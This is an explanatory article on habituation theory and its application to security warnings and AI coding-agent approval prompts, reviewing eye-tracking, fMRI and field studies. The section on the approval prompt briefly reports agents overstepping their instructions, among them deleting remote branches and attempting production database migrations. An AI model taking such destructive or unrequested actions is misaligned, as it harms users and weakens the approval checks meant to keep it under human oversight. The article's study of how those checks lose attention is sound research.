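# Habituation theory applied to software dialogs and AI agent approval prompts

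## What habituation is and how it is measured in software dialogs

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. People who move next to a railway line notice every train in the first week but few by the second month. Psychologists often call habituation the simplest form of learning. Davis and Egger note in their encyclopedia article *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* that practically every organism displays it, even those with very primitive nervous systems.

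Computer users see dialogs again and again, much as people who live by a railway hear trains. A browser warns about a certificate, a phone asks whether an app may use the microphone, and an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands) asks an engineer to allow the next command. These dialogs protect people only if someone looks at them. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) calls habituation a serious threat to the effectiveness of security warnings. If people habituate to dialogs as they do to bells and flashes of light, some eighty years of laboratory work should help designers predict when attention will fall and what will restore it.

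### Ruling out tired senses and tired muscles

When a bell rings near a cat, the cat may turn its head toward the sound. After many rings it turns less often and less far. The ear may have lost sensitivity, which physiologists call sensory adaptation, or the neck muscles may have tired. Davis and Egger explain how to exclude both causes. Electrodes at the first relay of the hearing pathway inside the brain record the same activity as at the first ring, so the ear has not lost sensitivity. Another stimulus that normally produces a head turn of the same size still does, so the muscles have not tired. The change must therefore be in the nervous system between the ear and the neck, and it must be specific to the bell.

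Habituation is generally defined as a decline in a behavioral response that results from repeated stimulation and does not involve sensory adaptation, sensory fatigue or muscle fatigue. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, quotes this definition from a 2009 paper.

Researchers who work with dialogs need an equivalent of the cat's second stimulus to tell habituation from fatigue, because a person who has looked at two hundred screenshots may just be tired. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) used pictures that appeared only once for this purpose. Its 22 participants viewed 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary programs six times each in a brain scanner, in random order, mixed with 20 one-off screenshots. The one-off pictures drew more brain activity than the last showing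 of the repeated ones, whereas general tiredness would have dampened the response to both. The control is imperfect because the one-off pictures all showed ordinary software rather than warnings, and the difference for warnings did not reach significance in one brain region (the right anterior insula). Still, the result makes tiredness alone an unlikely explanation for the weaker response to repeated pictures.

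"Warning fatigue", the popular name for the problem, is thus an unlucky one. Fatigue is what the definition leaves out.

### The ten properties

In 1966 Thompson and Spencer reviewed the existing experiments and identified nine regularities that recurred in a variety of organisms. *Habituation* (Groves and Thompson, 1970) discussed them again and proposed a theory of why they occur. The list then remained unchanged for almost forty years. In August 2007 fourteen researchers, including Thompson, met to review it, and *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) reported the outcome. They substantially changed only a few of the nine, mostly by adding detail, and added a tenth, long-term habituation. The ten are called parametric properties because they describe how habituation varies with repetition, timing, intensity and similarity.

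Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, applied the list to a new field, how rewards lose their effectiveness, and paired each property with a testable prediction. The right-hand column here does the same for a dialog box and contains only predictions, not findings.

| Property | What happens | What it would mean for a dialog box |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Response decrement | The response falls with repetition, then levels off | Each showing draws less attention than the one before, until the decline flattens out |
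| 2. Spontaneous recovery | After a period without the stimulus, the response returns at least in part | A user reads the dialog more closely on Monday morning than on Friday afternoon |
| 3. Potentiation of habituation | With each cycle of repetition and recovery, the response falls faster or further | Monday's renewed attention wears off sooner every week |
| 4. Effect of frequency | Closely spaced stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline, and a faster recovery once the response has levelled off | A dialog that appears every minute loses attention in fewer showings than a daily one, but regains it sooner after a pause |
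| 5. Effect of intensity | Weak stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline; very strong ones may produce none | A small gray box fades from notice before a full-screen red one |
| 6. Accumulation past the floor | Repetitions still have an effect after the response has levelled off | Showings that a user already ignores delay the return of attention |
| 7. Stimulus specificity and generalization | The decline carries over to other stimuli only in so far as they resemble the repeated one | Users read a dialog that looks new and skip one that looks familiar |
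| 8. Dishabituation | A different, usually strong stimulus revives the response to the old one | After an alarming alert, users read the old dialog again |
| 9. Habituation of dishabituation | The different stimulus revives less each time it recurs | The fifth alert does less for the old dialog than the first |
| 10. Long-term habituation | Part of the decline lasts for hours, days or weeks | A user who saw the dialog all last month starts this month less attentive than a newcomer |

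The wording of the properties has changed in ways that matter for software. Thompson and Spencer described the seventh property as generalization, meaning that habituation to one stimulus spreads to others. The 2009 text, quoted property by property in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019), describes it as specificity, meaning that a novel stimulus of the same kind can still get a response. Generalization and specificity are two ends of one scale, and much of the argument about dialog design is about where a given pair of dialogs falls on it. The 2009 text also allows for a response that rises before it falls because of sensitization, a general increase in responsiveness, so a dialog that holds attention for its first few showings does not refute the first property.

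The fourth and fifth properties describe what happens while the stimulus is repeating, and a later test can reverse the pattern. Davis and Egger report experiments in which animals responded less and less to weak stimuli at short intervals, consistent with both properties. But when the experimenters later gave all the animals the same intensity or the same interval, the larger lasting decline appeared in those that had earlier received strong stimuli or stimuli at long intervals. Part of the difference during training came from the stimulus conditions themselves, since a weak stimulus gets a weak response even without habituation. If one team of engineers sees a prompt every minute and another sees it every hour, a researcher would have to put both on the same schedule and then compare them to find out which has habituated more.

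Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues name leg flexion in cats with a severed spinal cord and the startle response in rats as typical of the responses on which the list of properties is based. An engineer reading a shell command is doing something very different, so each property needs its own test on dialogs.

### Stimulus, repetition and response in a dialog

Repetitions of a dialog can be counted in two ways, because its look (size, color, icon, and button arrangement) can stay the same while part of its text changes. Two experiments by Vance and colleagues illustrate this. In the laboratory, fifteen people saw pictures of forty security warnings on five consecutive days, each warning four times a day for three seconds. Half of the warnings always looked the same, so a repetition was another showing of an identical picture. In the field, 102 students installed apps from an Android app store that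 the researchers had built, and a warning listed the permissions each app requested. For one group, this warning kept its look for three weeks while the listed permissions changed from app to app, so a repetition was another showing of the same template with new contents. This is much closer to what most software does.

Participants in the scanner also saw far more warnings, 160 a day compared with 4.74 on an average weekday for students using the app store. Because habituation depends on how often warnings appear, a laboratory session can produce a habituation curve that ordinary computer use never would. Vance and colleagues concede this, and it was one of their reasons for running the field experiment.

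A habituated cat can stop turning its head toward a repeated stimulus, but people have to click a dialog that blocks the screen, however little they notice it. The number of clicks therefore doesn't show whether they have habituated. They can, however, look and read less before clicking, and the button they pick can change.

### Attention and choice

Habituation in the strict sense concerns how people look at and read a dialog. Vance and colleagues place it at the attention stage of a model of how people process warnings, and place habit, an automatic act triggered by a familiar cue, at the behavior stage. Attention and choice often change together, but either can change alone. An engineer who has learned a dialog's layout may need three glances instead of nine and still refuse the right requests. Her colleague may read every word and allow the request anyway because the work cannot go on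 without it. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues acknowledge that users fail to heed warnings for various reasons, though they consider habituation a major one.

In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) objected that previous research had only inferred habituation to warnings or had measured it through some related behavior. The review table in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* supports this criticism, classing seven of eleven earlier studies as inference. In one of the seven, a 2012 experiment by Krol and colleagues, 81 percent of participants ignored a download warning, and 56 percent of those later attributed this to their daily exposure to warnings. The experiment did not observe their response declining, and because habituation needs no conscious awareness, participants' own explanations of a single decision are weak evidence for or against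 it.

### Five measures

Eye tracking comes closest to observing attention directly. It counts fixations, the short pauses the eye makes between jumps. People make fewer fixations on a picture they have seen before, even when they do not consciously recognize it, which psychologists call the eye-movement memory effect. A falling number of fixations on the same dialog is therefore a good sign of habituation. In the laboratory experiment by Vance and colleagues, participants made about nine fixations per picture on the first day. Moving dialogs distort the count because the eye cannot settle on a box that jiggles or grows, so the researchers set the starting levels to zero and compared only the changes from there.

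Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in the brain as an indirect measure of nerve cell activity. Repetition suppression is the drop in that signal when a person sees the same thing again. Because fMRI shows where the signal changes, researchers can tell a weaker response in the visual areas from a change elsewhere. Location also helps them interpret the results. Kirwan and colleagues found falling activity in most of the regions that responded to repetition but rising activity in two, the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus. Both belong to a network that becomes more active when the mind wanders. The test setting is unusual, since participants lie on their backs in a noisy tube with their heads held still and press buttons. The method also needs many repetitions to yield a reliable signal.

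Cursor tracking needs only software, so it suits an office better than fMRI does. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used both methods, in separate experiments, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. The idea is that someone who moves the cursor straight to the button is not reading. *Mouse Behavior as an Index of Phishing Awareness* gives this some support from a different task, in which people sorted emails and slow cursor movements were associated with high awareness of phishing. But cursor speed also depends on the mouse, the distance to the button and the person's skill, and there is no cursor movement to measure when someone answers a prompt from the keyboard.

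Response time, measured from when the dialog appears to when the user answers, is the easiest measure to collect because ordinary logs can record it. It is also the easiest to misread, because people answer faster as they learn where the buttons are, even if they are just as careful. Very short times are stronger evidence that the user didn't read the dialog, since nobody reads a three-line command in half a second.

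The remaining measure, adherence, is the share of warnings after which a person takes the safer option. Researchers must first define the safer option. Vance and colleagues named four permissions that no app should have, among them the right to sell the user's web-browsing data, and quizzed participants on them beforehand. Of the 7,248 warnings that followed, only the 2,695 that contained such a permission counted toward adherence. A participant adhered by refusing to install the app. A person who refuses everything scores 100 percent, so a high score means little without the refusal rate for harmless requests.

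### The approval prompt

According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code asks users for approval by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. The question and the options to allow or refuse stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the proposed command or edit changes, so these prompts resemble the app-store warning more than the pictures in the scanner.

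Suppose an engineer tells the agent to clean up old branches, the parallel copies of a codebase on which people work. The agent asks for approval to list the branches, then to compare two of them, then to delete branches on the shared server. All three prompts appear in the same frame, and the third may be no longer than the others. Anthropic's incident log has a similar case, in which an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction. An agent for operations work would use the same frame to request approval for deployments, database migrations or cancelling jobs on a cluster. The log has examples of these too, such as attempted migrations against a production database.

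Users can reduce the number of prompts by setting rules that always allow certain actions. A narrow rule, such as one for code formatters, removes some of the most repetitive prompts and leaves the rest. Many users go further and allow all shell commands, so the commands that can do the most damage also run without a prompt.

Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of prompts and that over time they stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. The 93 percent figure alone doesn't establish habituation, because habituation is a decline and a single acceptance rate can't show one. If 93 percent of requests are harmless, a fully attentive engineer will also accept 93 percent. A better measure of the choice is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer refuses, which is the equivalent of adherence for agent prompts. It is hard to measure in real work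 because dangerous actions are rare and somebody has to recognize them. For a test of its automatic approval system, Anthropic could assemble only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. These came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set would not include actions that an inattentive engineer allowed and nobody noticed afterwards.

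## How theories of habituation explain its properties

Someone who has stopped reading a dialog might start again after a pause, a redesign, a loud interruption or a move to another desk. The decline alone doesn't show which of these would work. Theories of habituation make different predictions because they attribute the decline to different mechanisms. The three dominant theories have been Sokolov's comparator theory, Groves and Thompson's dual-process theory and Wagner's SOP model.

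All three theories can account for a response that falls with repetition and recovers with rest. This is weak evidence for any of them, because a very simple model behaves the same way. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) describes one with a single leaky memory x. Each stimulus u adds to the memory, which drains between stimuli (dx/dt = βu − αx), and the response y shrinks as the memory fills (y = u/(1 + x^N), with N at least 1). An electronic circuit with a capacitor and a diode behaves in much the same way. To choose between the theories, experimenters have to test other properties, above all how the response changes with a new stimulus, after an interruption or in a new place.

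### Matching the input against a stored model

Evgeny Sokolov, a Soviet physiologist, proposed the comparator theory around 1960 to explain the orienting response, the turn of the eyes, head or attention toward something new. As *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) summarizes the theory, repeating a stimulus leaves a model of it in the nervous system, which compares each new input with that model. A mismatch triggers the orienting response. The better the match, the more strongly the nervous system inhibits the response, and this inhibition is habituation.

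Comparator theory explains stimulus specificity because a different stimulus doesn't match the stored model. It also implies that a tone softer than the usual one should revive the response, since the softer tone doesn't match either. The theory is less clear about which features the model contains. Qi, Treloar and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, showed mice a black disk that swept across an overhead screen like a bird of prey, until the mice mostly stopped freezing at it. When the disk then crossed the screen at a right angle to its old path, they froze on 33 percent of trials, compared with 44 percent for the old path, a difference well within chance. The theory fits this result if the stored model leaves out direction, but it couldn't have predicted that omission. The mice had also been walking about, so they had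 already seen the disk from many angles.

Some evidence favors theories in which animals compare each stimulus with what they expect over theories in which habituation depends only on the number of repetitions. In a doctoral thesis on domestic chicks, Dissegna found that the chicks' freezing response to a loud sound habituated less the more entropy, or uncertainty, each new repetition added to the sequence.

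### Two processes that add up

Groves and Thompson based their theory on recordings from nerve cells in the spinal cords of cats. Some cells responded less with each repetition of a stimulus, while others responded more at first and only later declined. Groves and Thompson assigned the two types to separate systems. Habituation develops in the direct pathway from stimulus to response, and sensitization develops in a "state system" that sets the general level of arousal. The two processes run independently, and the nervous system combines their output into the observed response.

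This explains why a response sometimes rises before it falls. It also explains the effect of intensity. A weak stimulus hardly arouses the animal, so the decline in the direct pathway is visible, while a very strong stimulus can cause enough arousal to hide that decline.

On this theory, dishabituation leaves habituation in place. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* (Poon and Young, 2006) describes it as sensitization superimposed on habituation. Suppose that repetition has reduced a response from 10 units to 4, and that a sudden noise then adds 3 units of arousal. The response rises to 7, but the direct pathway still contributes only 4. Once the animal calms down, the response drops back to 4 without further repetition.

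### The SOP model and a worked example

Allan Wagner published the SOP model ("Sometimes Opponent Processes") in 1981 as a quantitative version of his earlier priming theory. In that theory, a stimulus is primed, and so has less effect, if its representation is already active in short-term memory. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues argue that SOP is the only one of the three theories quantitative enough to make fairly unambiguous predictions about a broad range of phenomena. They used it to simulate all ten properties.

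The model represents a stimulus as a large set of elements. At any moment each element is in one of three states:

- **I** (inactive): the stimulus can activate the element.
- **A1** (primary activity): the element contributes to the response.
- **A2** (secondary activity): the element contributes nothing to the response in these simulations, and the stimulus cannot activate it.

While the stimulus is present, it moves each inactive element to A1 with probability p1 per moment, the model's unit of time. Elements then pass from A1 to A2 with probability pd1 and from A2 back to I with probability pd2. They cannot return directly from A2 to A1. Because elements typically leave A2 slowly, some are still there if the stimulus soon recurs, and it cannot move those elements to A1.

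In the published example the stimulus lasts one moment, with p1 = 0.8, pd1 = 0.1 and pd2 = 0.02. It moves 80 percent of the elements into A1. One moment later a tenth of those have passed to A2, which leaves 0.72 in A1 and 0.08 in A2. In general, n moments after this peak,

A1(n) = 0.8 × 0.9^n

A2(n) = 0.98^n − 0.9^n

From each moment to the next, nine tenths of the elements in A1 stay there and the other tenth move to A2. Of the elements already in A2, 98 percent stay. Adding these to the elements arriving from A1 gives the second formula. All elements outside A1 and A2 are inactive.

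| Moments after the peak | Inactive (I) | Primary (A1) | Secondary (A2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 32 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

If the same stimulus returns after 32 moments, only 48 percent of the elements are inactive. The stimulus moves four fifths of these, or 0.39 of all the elements, into A1, where 0.03 remain from the first presentation. The second peak is therefore about 0.41, half the size of the first. The peak would be 0.69 after 100 moments and almost the full 0.80 after 250. This return of the response with time is called spontaneous recovery.

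The same arithmetic predicts the effect of frequency. Four showings at intervals of 32 moments produce peaks of 0.80, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.40, so the response levels off almost immediately. At intervals of 8 moments, the peaks are 0.80, 0.53, 0.34 and 0.25. The second peak is higher than at 32-moment intervals because many elements are still in A1 from the first showing, but the fourth is much lower. At intervals of 2 moments, the leftover activity pushes the second peak slightly above the first, so SOP can produce an early rise in the response without any change in arousal.

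Wagner called this mechanism self-generated priming because the stimulus primes itself. The priming wears off as the elements leave A2, so it cannot by itself explain a decline in responding that persists the next day.

### How the surroundings can carry habituation over to another day

Wagner proposed a second kind of priming, retrieval-generated priming, to explain the long-term decline. With repetition, an animal may learn to link the stimulus with the place, or context, where it occurs, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to link a signal with food. When the animal returns there, the context retrieves the stimulus from memory. In the model, the context moves elements of the stimulus straight from I to A2, with probability p2 = A1(context) × V, where V is the strength of the link. Fewer elements are then available at the first presentation of the day, even though the last one was long ago.

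Several of the ten properties follow from the growth of V, the strength of the link. The link gets stronger with every session, so the response recovers less between sessions, which is called potentiation of habituation. The growth of V also explains accumulation past the floor, in which further showings deepen habituation even after the response has nearly stopped falling. In a simulation by Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues, with showings 32 moments apart, the response was nearly the same after four showings as after ten, but ten showings led to a smaller response in the next session.

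The link between context and stimulus strengthens by L+ × A1(context) × A1(stimulus) while both are in A1, and weakens by L− × A1(context) × A2(stimulus) while the context is in A1 and the stimulus is in A2, where L+ and L− are learning rates. In the worked example, the A1 values add up to 8 over the whole course of the stimulus and the A2 values to 40. If the context stayed equally active all session, the link could grow only if L+ were more than five times L−. The simulations therefore assume that the stimulus disrupts the processing of its surroundings, so that the context stays active for a few moments while the stimulus is in A1, then fades while the stimulus is in A2. This assumption is plausible, but the modelers added it because learning about the context would otherwise fail, so the simulations' success is not independent evidence for it.

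SOP does not explain the effect of intensity well within a session. The simulations treat p1 as the strength of the stimulus, but the response to a weak stimulus does not decline faster than the response to a strong one. By the arithmetic above, the peak for p1 = 0.2 falls by a tenth after 32 moments, from 0.20 to 0.18, while the peak for p1 = 0.8 falls by half. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues themselves call the lower responding to weak stimuli within a session a mere performance effect. The dual-process theory, in which arousal offsets the decline, explains the fifth property better. SOP does better when a later test uses a common intensity. In SOP, strong stimuli build a stronger link to the context and so leave a larger lasting decline, as in the animal experiments that Davis and Egger report.

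### Does a change of context restore the response?

If the link to the context maintains long-term habituation, an animal should respond more to a habituated stimulus in a different place. It should also respond more after spending time in the old place without the stimulus, because the link then weakens, a process called extinction. *The Sometimes Context-Specific Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Jorquera and Vogel, 2021) reports that, of 60 studies of such predictions reviewed by Dissegna and colleagues, 47 found context-specific habituation in at least some procedures. The positive cases range from worms with a few hundred neurons to humans. For instance, rats that had grown tolerant to morphine in one place lost much of that tolerance when they received the drug in another.

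The human experiments closest to computer work concern attention. In one that Dissegna and colleagues describe, people performed a visual task while a distractor kept appearing on the screen, and it captured their attention less and less. The next day, some participants did the task without the distractor and others did no task. On the third day, the distractor again captured the attention of those who had practiced without it, but not of those who had skipped the task. Both groups had gone equally long without the distractor, so time alone cannot explain the difference. In a follow-up study that used the background picture as the context, switching from a countryside to an industrial landscape also made the distractor capture attention again. By contrast, neither a new background image nor new furniture in the room restored skin conductance, a measure of arousal.

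Qi and colleagues report the largest recent effect, from the experiments with the sweeping disk. After 130 sweeps in about nine minutes, mice froze on 29.6 percent of trials when the arena stayed the same and on 89.0 percent when the walls and floor had changed, compared with 92.5 percent for mice without any habituation. The change was also reversible, as mice that started in the old arena froze on 33 percent of trials there, 80 percent in the other arena the next day, and 30 percent in the old arena several days later.

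However, a new place can raise responses for reasons unrelated to a learned link. It may distract or frighten the animal, or make the stimulus look different. Hall and Channell found in 1985 that rats which had stopped turning toward a flashing light started again in a new context, but not if they had first had a chance to get used to that context. Careful experimenters therefore familiarize their animals with both places, but the mice had no such preparation. Mice that visited the changed arena a second time still froze on 85 percent of trials. This is some evidence that novelty isn't the whole explanation, though a single earlier session may not have made the arena familiar. Qi and colleagues conclude only that their results are compatible with Wagner's theory and do not provide support for it.

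Whether context matters also depends on which response the experimenter measures. Jordan, Strasser and McHale recorded two responses to the same stimulus in the same rats. Habituation of lick suppression, a pause in drinking when the stimulus occurs, weakened in a new context, but habituation of the startle response did not. Pinto, Becerra and colleagues (2014), in *Especificidad contextual diferencial*, tested a similar contrast in people and found that habituation was specific to the context for heart rate but not for the startle blink. Jordan and colleagues suggested that startle, which begins after about 10 milliseconds and peaks at about 50, may be over too quickly for a link with the context to form.

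Other results conflict with SOP more directly. According to the model, time spent in a context before habituation starts should make no difference, because there is no stimulus yet to link the context with. But such exposure weakened later habituation in crabs and nematodes, though not in earthworms. Long-term habituation can also occur without any sign of a link between context and stimulus. Nematodes with a mutation in the *nmr-1* gene habituated over the long term about as well as others but showed no effect of context. Crabs that, before training, received a drug that inhibits protein synthesis also stayed habituated when their surroundings changed. Context therefore seems to contribute to long-term habituation of some responses, but it cannot be the only cause.

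Hall and Rodríguez, whose account Dissegna and colleagues include in their review, propose instead that a stimulus loses its effect because nothing follows it, rather than because the animal expects it. Context can still matter in this account, but as a cue to whether the stimulus has consequences there. The two theories are hard to tell apart for a harmless noise in a cage, but their predictions differ when a fully expected stimulus does have consequences. Wagner's theory still predicts a decline in the response, while Hall and Rodríguez's predicts little or none.

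### Where the predictions differ

The theories differ most clearly on context specificity. The dual-process theory does not include a link between a stimulus and its surroundings. Researchers disagree about Sokolov's comparator theory. Pinto and colleagues group it with the theories that predict no effect of context, but Dissegna and colleagues point out that the stored model could include features of the surroundings, in which case a new room would itself be a mismatch.

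Faster recovery after frequent stimulation can't decide between the theories, because SOP and the model by Smart and colleagues both explain it. In SOP, closely spaced presentations form a weaker link between the context and the stimulus, so less of the decline lasts until the next session. The model by Smart and colleagues produces the same pattern without context, using two leaky memories in series, one fast and one slow. Frequent stimulation keeps the fast memory full, so little passes to the slow one and the response returns sooner. An experimenter who wants evidence for SOP has to vary where the animal spends the break. If SOP is right, time in the original surroundings without the stimulus should restore more of the response than the same time elsewhere.

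According to the comparator theory, a softer tone should revive the orienting response because it doesn't match the repeated one, whereas according to the dual-process theory, the response should be even weaker because repetition has weakened the direct pathway and the input is weaker too. None of the theories predicts how different a stimulus must be to count as new. In the simulations of the seventh property, for instance, the new stimulus is assigned 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of the old one's link to the context, and this percentage determines the response. Anyone who wants to apply the theories to two dialogs has to measure their similarity separately.

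Under the formal criteria in Smart and colleagues, dishabituation needs a separate test, in which the experimenter adds the new stimulus to the series instead of substituting it for the old one, then records the next response to the old one. SOP explains dishabituation by limited capacity. A distractor speeds up the decay of the elements that the old stimulus has left in A1 and A2, so they become available sooner. In the worked example, 0.49 of the elements are in A2 after 32 moments. If a distractor returned half of them to inactivity, the second peak would be 0.61 instead of 0.41. In SOP, the distractor therefore removes part of the habituation, whereas in the dual-process theory it leaves the habituation in place and adds arousal. With repetition, the distractor develops its own link to the context and loses some of its effect, which explains the ninth property.

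Experiments can test this disagreement. Added arousal should also increase responses to stimuli that the animal has never habituated to, and it should subside by itself. If a distractor only clears A2, it should not affect responses to a stimulus that hasn't been presented recently, and it should have little effect on responses to the old stimulus once its elements have become inactive anyway. Studies of the sea slug *Aplysia* found differences between dishabituation and sensitization in behavior and the cells involved. However, Poon and Young report that later work traced these differences to an interaction between habituation and inhibition in some modulatory pathways, and they still consider dishabituation a form of sensitization. SOP has also become harder to distinguish from its rival, because its current version also allows an arousing context to raise p1. The two mechanisms can operate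 together, and a test with only the old stimulus cannot separate them.

### Habituation as efficient use of information

The three theories describe how a response declines, while newer work tries to explain why a decline would be useful. Samuel Gershman, whose model Smart and colleagues discuss, derives habituation from optimal statistical filtering. In his model, the best filter gradually discounts recurring background stimulation.

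*Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* (Nicoletti, Bruzzone and colleagues, 2025) also takes energy use into account. Its model has a receptor, a readout and a store. A signal activates the receptor, which increases the readout (the response), and the readout slowly fills the store. The store inhibits the receptor, so the response to the next signal is smaller. Without using context, this mechanism reproduces potentiation, spontaneous recovery, the effects of intensity and frequency, and accumulation past the floor, in which stimulation that continues after the response has levelled off lengthens recovery (by about 5 percent in the model).

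The researchers then calculated the mutual information between signal and readout, which measures how much one can learn about the strength of the signal from the size of the response. For suitable settings, mutual information rose even as the response shrank, because it depends on how closely the response tracks the signal, not on the response's average size. The gain was greatest at an intermediate level of habituation. With very strong habituation, the system produced so much storage that mutual information fell again.

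Storage also uses energy. To find the best compromise for a constant signal, Nicoletti and colleagues maximized γ × information − (1 − γ) × energy use, where γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight on information. The best settings were roughly where repeated signals produced the largest gain in information, at what they call the onset of habituation. The model also captured the main components of the decline in neural activity recorded from a zebrafish larva that repeatedly saw a looming shape.

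On this account, a well-tuned system should lose some of its response, but a complete loss is a fault. The model has a single signal that varies only in strength, so it can't be used to predict dishabituation or responses to novel stimuli. It also doesn't cover a stimulus whose meaning changes while its appearance stays the same, as with an approval prompt.

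## How attention to a repeated dialog falls and recovers after a break

In 2015 Anderson and colleagues reported that activity in the brain's visual processing centers dropped dramatically between the first and second showing of a security warning, then fell further with later ones. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures, though they may have needed less time because they remembered it.

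A large early drop fits the first parametric property, under which the response falls and then levels off. Kirwan and colleagues found that brain activity was still falling at the sixth and last showing of each picture, and they describe the decline as linear. The two findings are compatible because a test for a linear trend detects an overall fall across showings, and a curve that drops steeply and then flattens will usually pass it too.

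Neither experiment found an initial rise in attention, which sensitization could have produced. Advertising researchers do describe such a rise, in which an advertisement "wears in" over its first few showings, becoming more effective as people get familiar with it, before it wears out. Kirwan and colleagues contrast this with warnings, for which repetition reduces attention from the start.

People have usually seen security warnings before they are shown one in a scanner. Kirwan and colleagues didn't ask participants which of the warnings they already knew, but all the participants used computers regularly. If habituation from everyday use had carried over in full, their response would have fallen little between the first and second showings. Perhaps they hadn't seen those particular warnings before, or not for some time, or perhaps the unfamiliar setting revived their attention. Data from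 a single session can't show which explanation is right.

### Five days in the scanner

Vance and colleagues extended the measurements to a working week in their laboratory experiment. They recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29 at an American university but excluded one because of a scanner fault. The other 15 came in at the same time each day. Besides the 160 warning pictures, half of them from warnings with a changing look, they saw 20 screenshots of ordinary software four times each and 20 new screenshots once. The 260 pictures appeared in random order and took about 15 minutes. Participants rated the severity of each picture's content 99.8 percent of the time, and on average they rated the warnings as more severe than the ordinary screenshots. They were therefore still doing the task, so the falling response is less likely to have come from people who had given up.

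| Day | Mean number of fixations | Mean total fixation time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.10 | 2.35 seconds |
| 2 | 8.08 | 2.20 seconds |
| 3 | 8.09 | 2.14 seconds |
| 4 | 7.71 | 2.11 seconds |
| 5 | 7.35 | 2.08 seconds |

The number of fixations fell by 19 percent over the week, and more than half of that drop came between the first and second days. Fixation time fell by 11 percent. Even on the fifth day, participants looked at a picture for more than two of the three seconds it was shown, but they had little else to look at and could not dismiss it.

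These averages seem to combine the unchanging and the changing warnings, since the statistical analysis of fixations covers 11,976 viewings, almost the 12,000 expected if 15 people each viewed 160 warning pictures a day for five days. Vance and colleagues also estimated that, for unchanging warnings alone, fixations fell by 0.115 per showing, or about 2.2 from the first showing to the twentieth.

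Researchers disagree about why brain activity falls with repetition. Some think nerve cells that have just responded need time before they can respond fully again, which would be closer to fatigue than to learning. Others think the brain responds less to whatever it expects. The timing in this experiment favors the second explanation, or at least a form of learning, because the same warning reappeared after about three minutes on average within a session, and sessions were a day apart. However, in their appendix, Vance and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that both mechanisms contribute.

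The 2018 article's five-day scanner experiment had already appeared in a 2017 conference paper by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, so a reader could easily count it twice. The 2017 experiment recruited 16 people and lost one to a scanner fault, and its daily fixation averages and test statistics are identical to those in the 2018 article. Both papers report the same data from the same 15 people. The 2018 article adds further analyses and a field experiment.

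### How much attention came back overnight

Vance and colleagues measured spontaneous recovery by comparing the last showing of each warning on one day with its first showing on the next. Participants made 0.37 more fixations after the break.

In the fitted decline within a day, participants made 0.254 fewer fixations with each further showing, so they lost about 0.76 between the first and fourth showing. A night's rest restored roughly half of that. The other half, about 0.39 fixations, would add up to about 1.6 over the four nights of the experiment, close to the fall of 1.75 in the daily averages. As Vance and colleagues conclude, the recovery was too small to make up for the decline. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) presents the recovery to designers as good news, without mentioning how incomplete it was.

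The estimate is also less certain than it looks. The standard deviation of individual changes was 3.17 fixations, more than eight times the average gain. The test treats nearly 2,400 comparisons as independent, but they came from only 15 people, and viewings by the same person tend to be similar. A test that accounted for this would probably give a wider margin of error.

The brain scans also showed that some of the response returned. Activity recovered significantly in four regions: the left and right ventral visual stream, which helps people recognize what they see, and the left and right inferior frontal gyrus. These largely overlap with the regions where activity had fallen within a session.

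The decline from day to day appeared instead in the left and right insula. Kirwan and colleagues connect the front part of the insula with arousal and the anticipation of something bad. One possible reading is that the visual response to a warning partly resets each night while the sense of alarm fades over the week, so someone who looks closely at a dialog on Tuesday morning may still be less alarmed by it than on Monday. This is speculative, because a region that misses the threshold for significance may still have changed.

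### Three weeks of installing apps

In the second experiment by Vance and colleagues, participants had a decision to make, unlike people in a scanner, who can't act on a warning and have nothing to gain or lose from it. The analysis included the 102 of 134 students who took part for at least seven days. Fifty-five of them saw a permission warning that always looked the same, and 47 saw one whose appearance changed.

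On each of 15 weekdays, the app store offered ten little-known apps from a new category, such as travel or finance. The students had to install three on their own phones and rank them. They believed the store had no connection with the researchers, who said they could not vouch for its apps. Most of the permissions in the warnings were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. The four forbidden permissions were selling web-browsing data, charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, and recording audio from the microphone at any time.

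Students who reviewed too many apps with forbidden permissions risked losing their course credit. The store ensured that at least one of the first three apps a student chose each day requested a forbidden permission, and each further app had a 50 percent chance of doing so. A student who refused an app had to find another, so careful students saw more warnings. A student who always installed the first three apps would have seen 45 warnings in three weeks, but students saw 71 on average.

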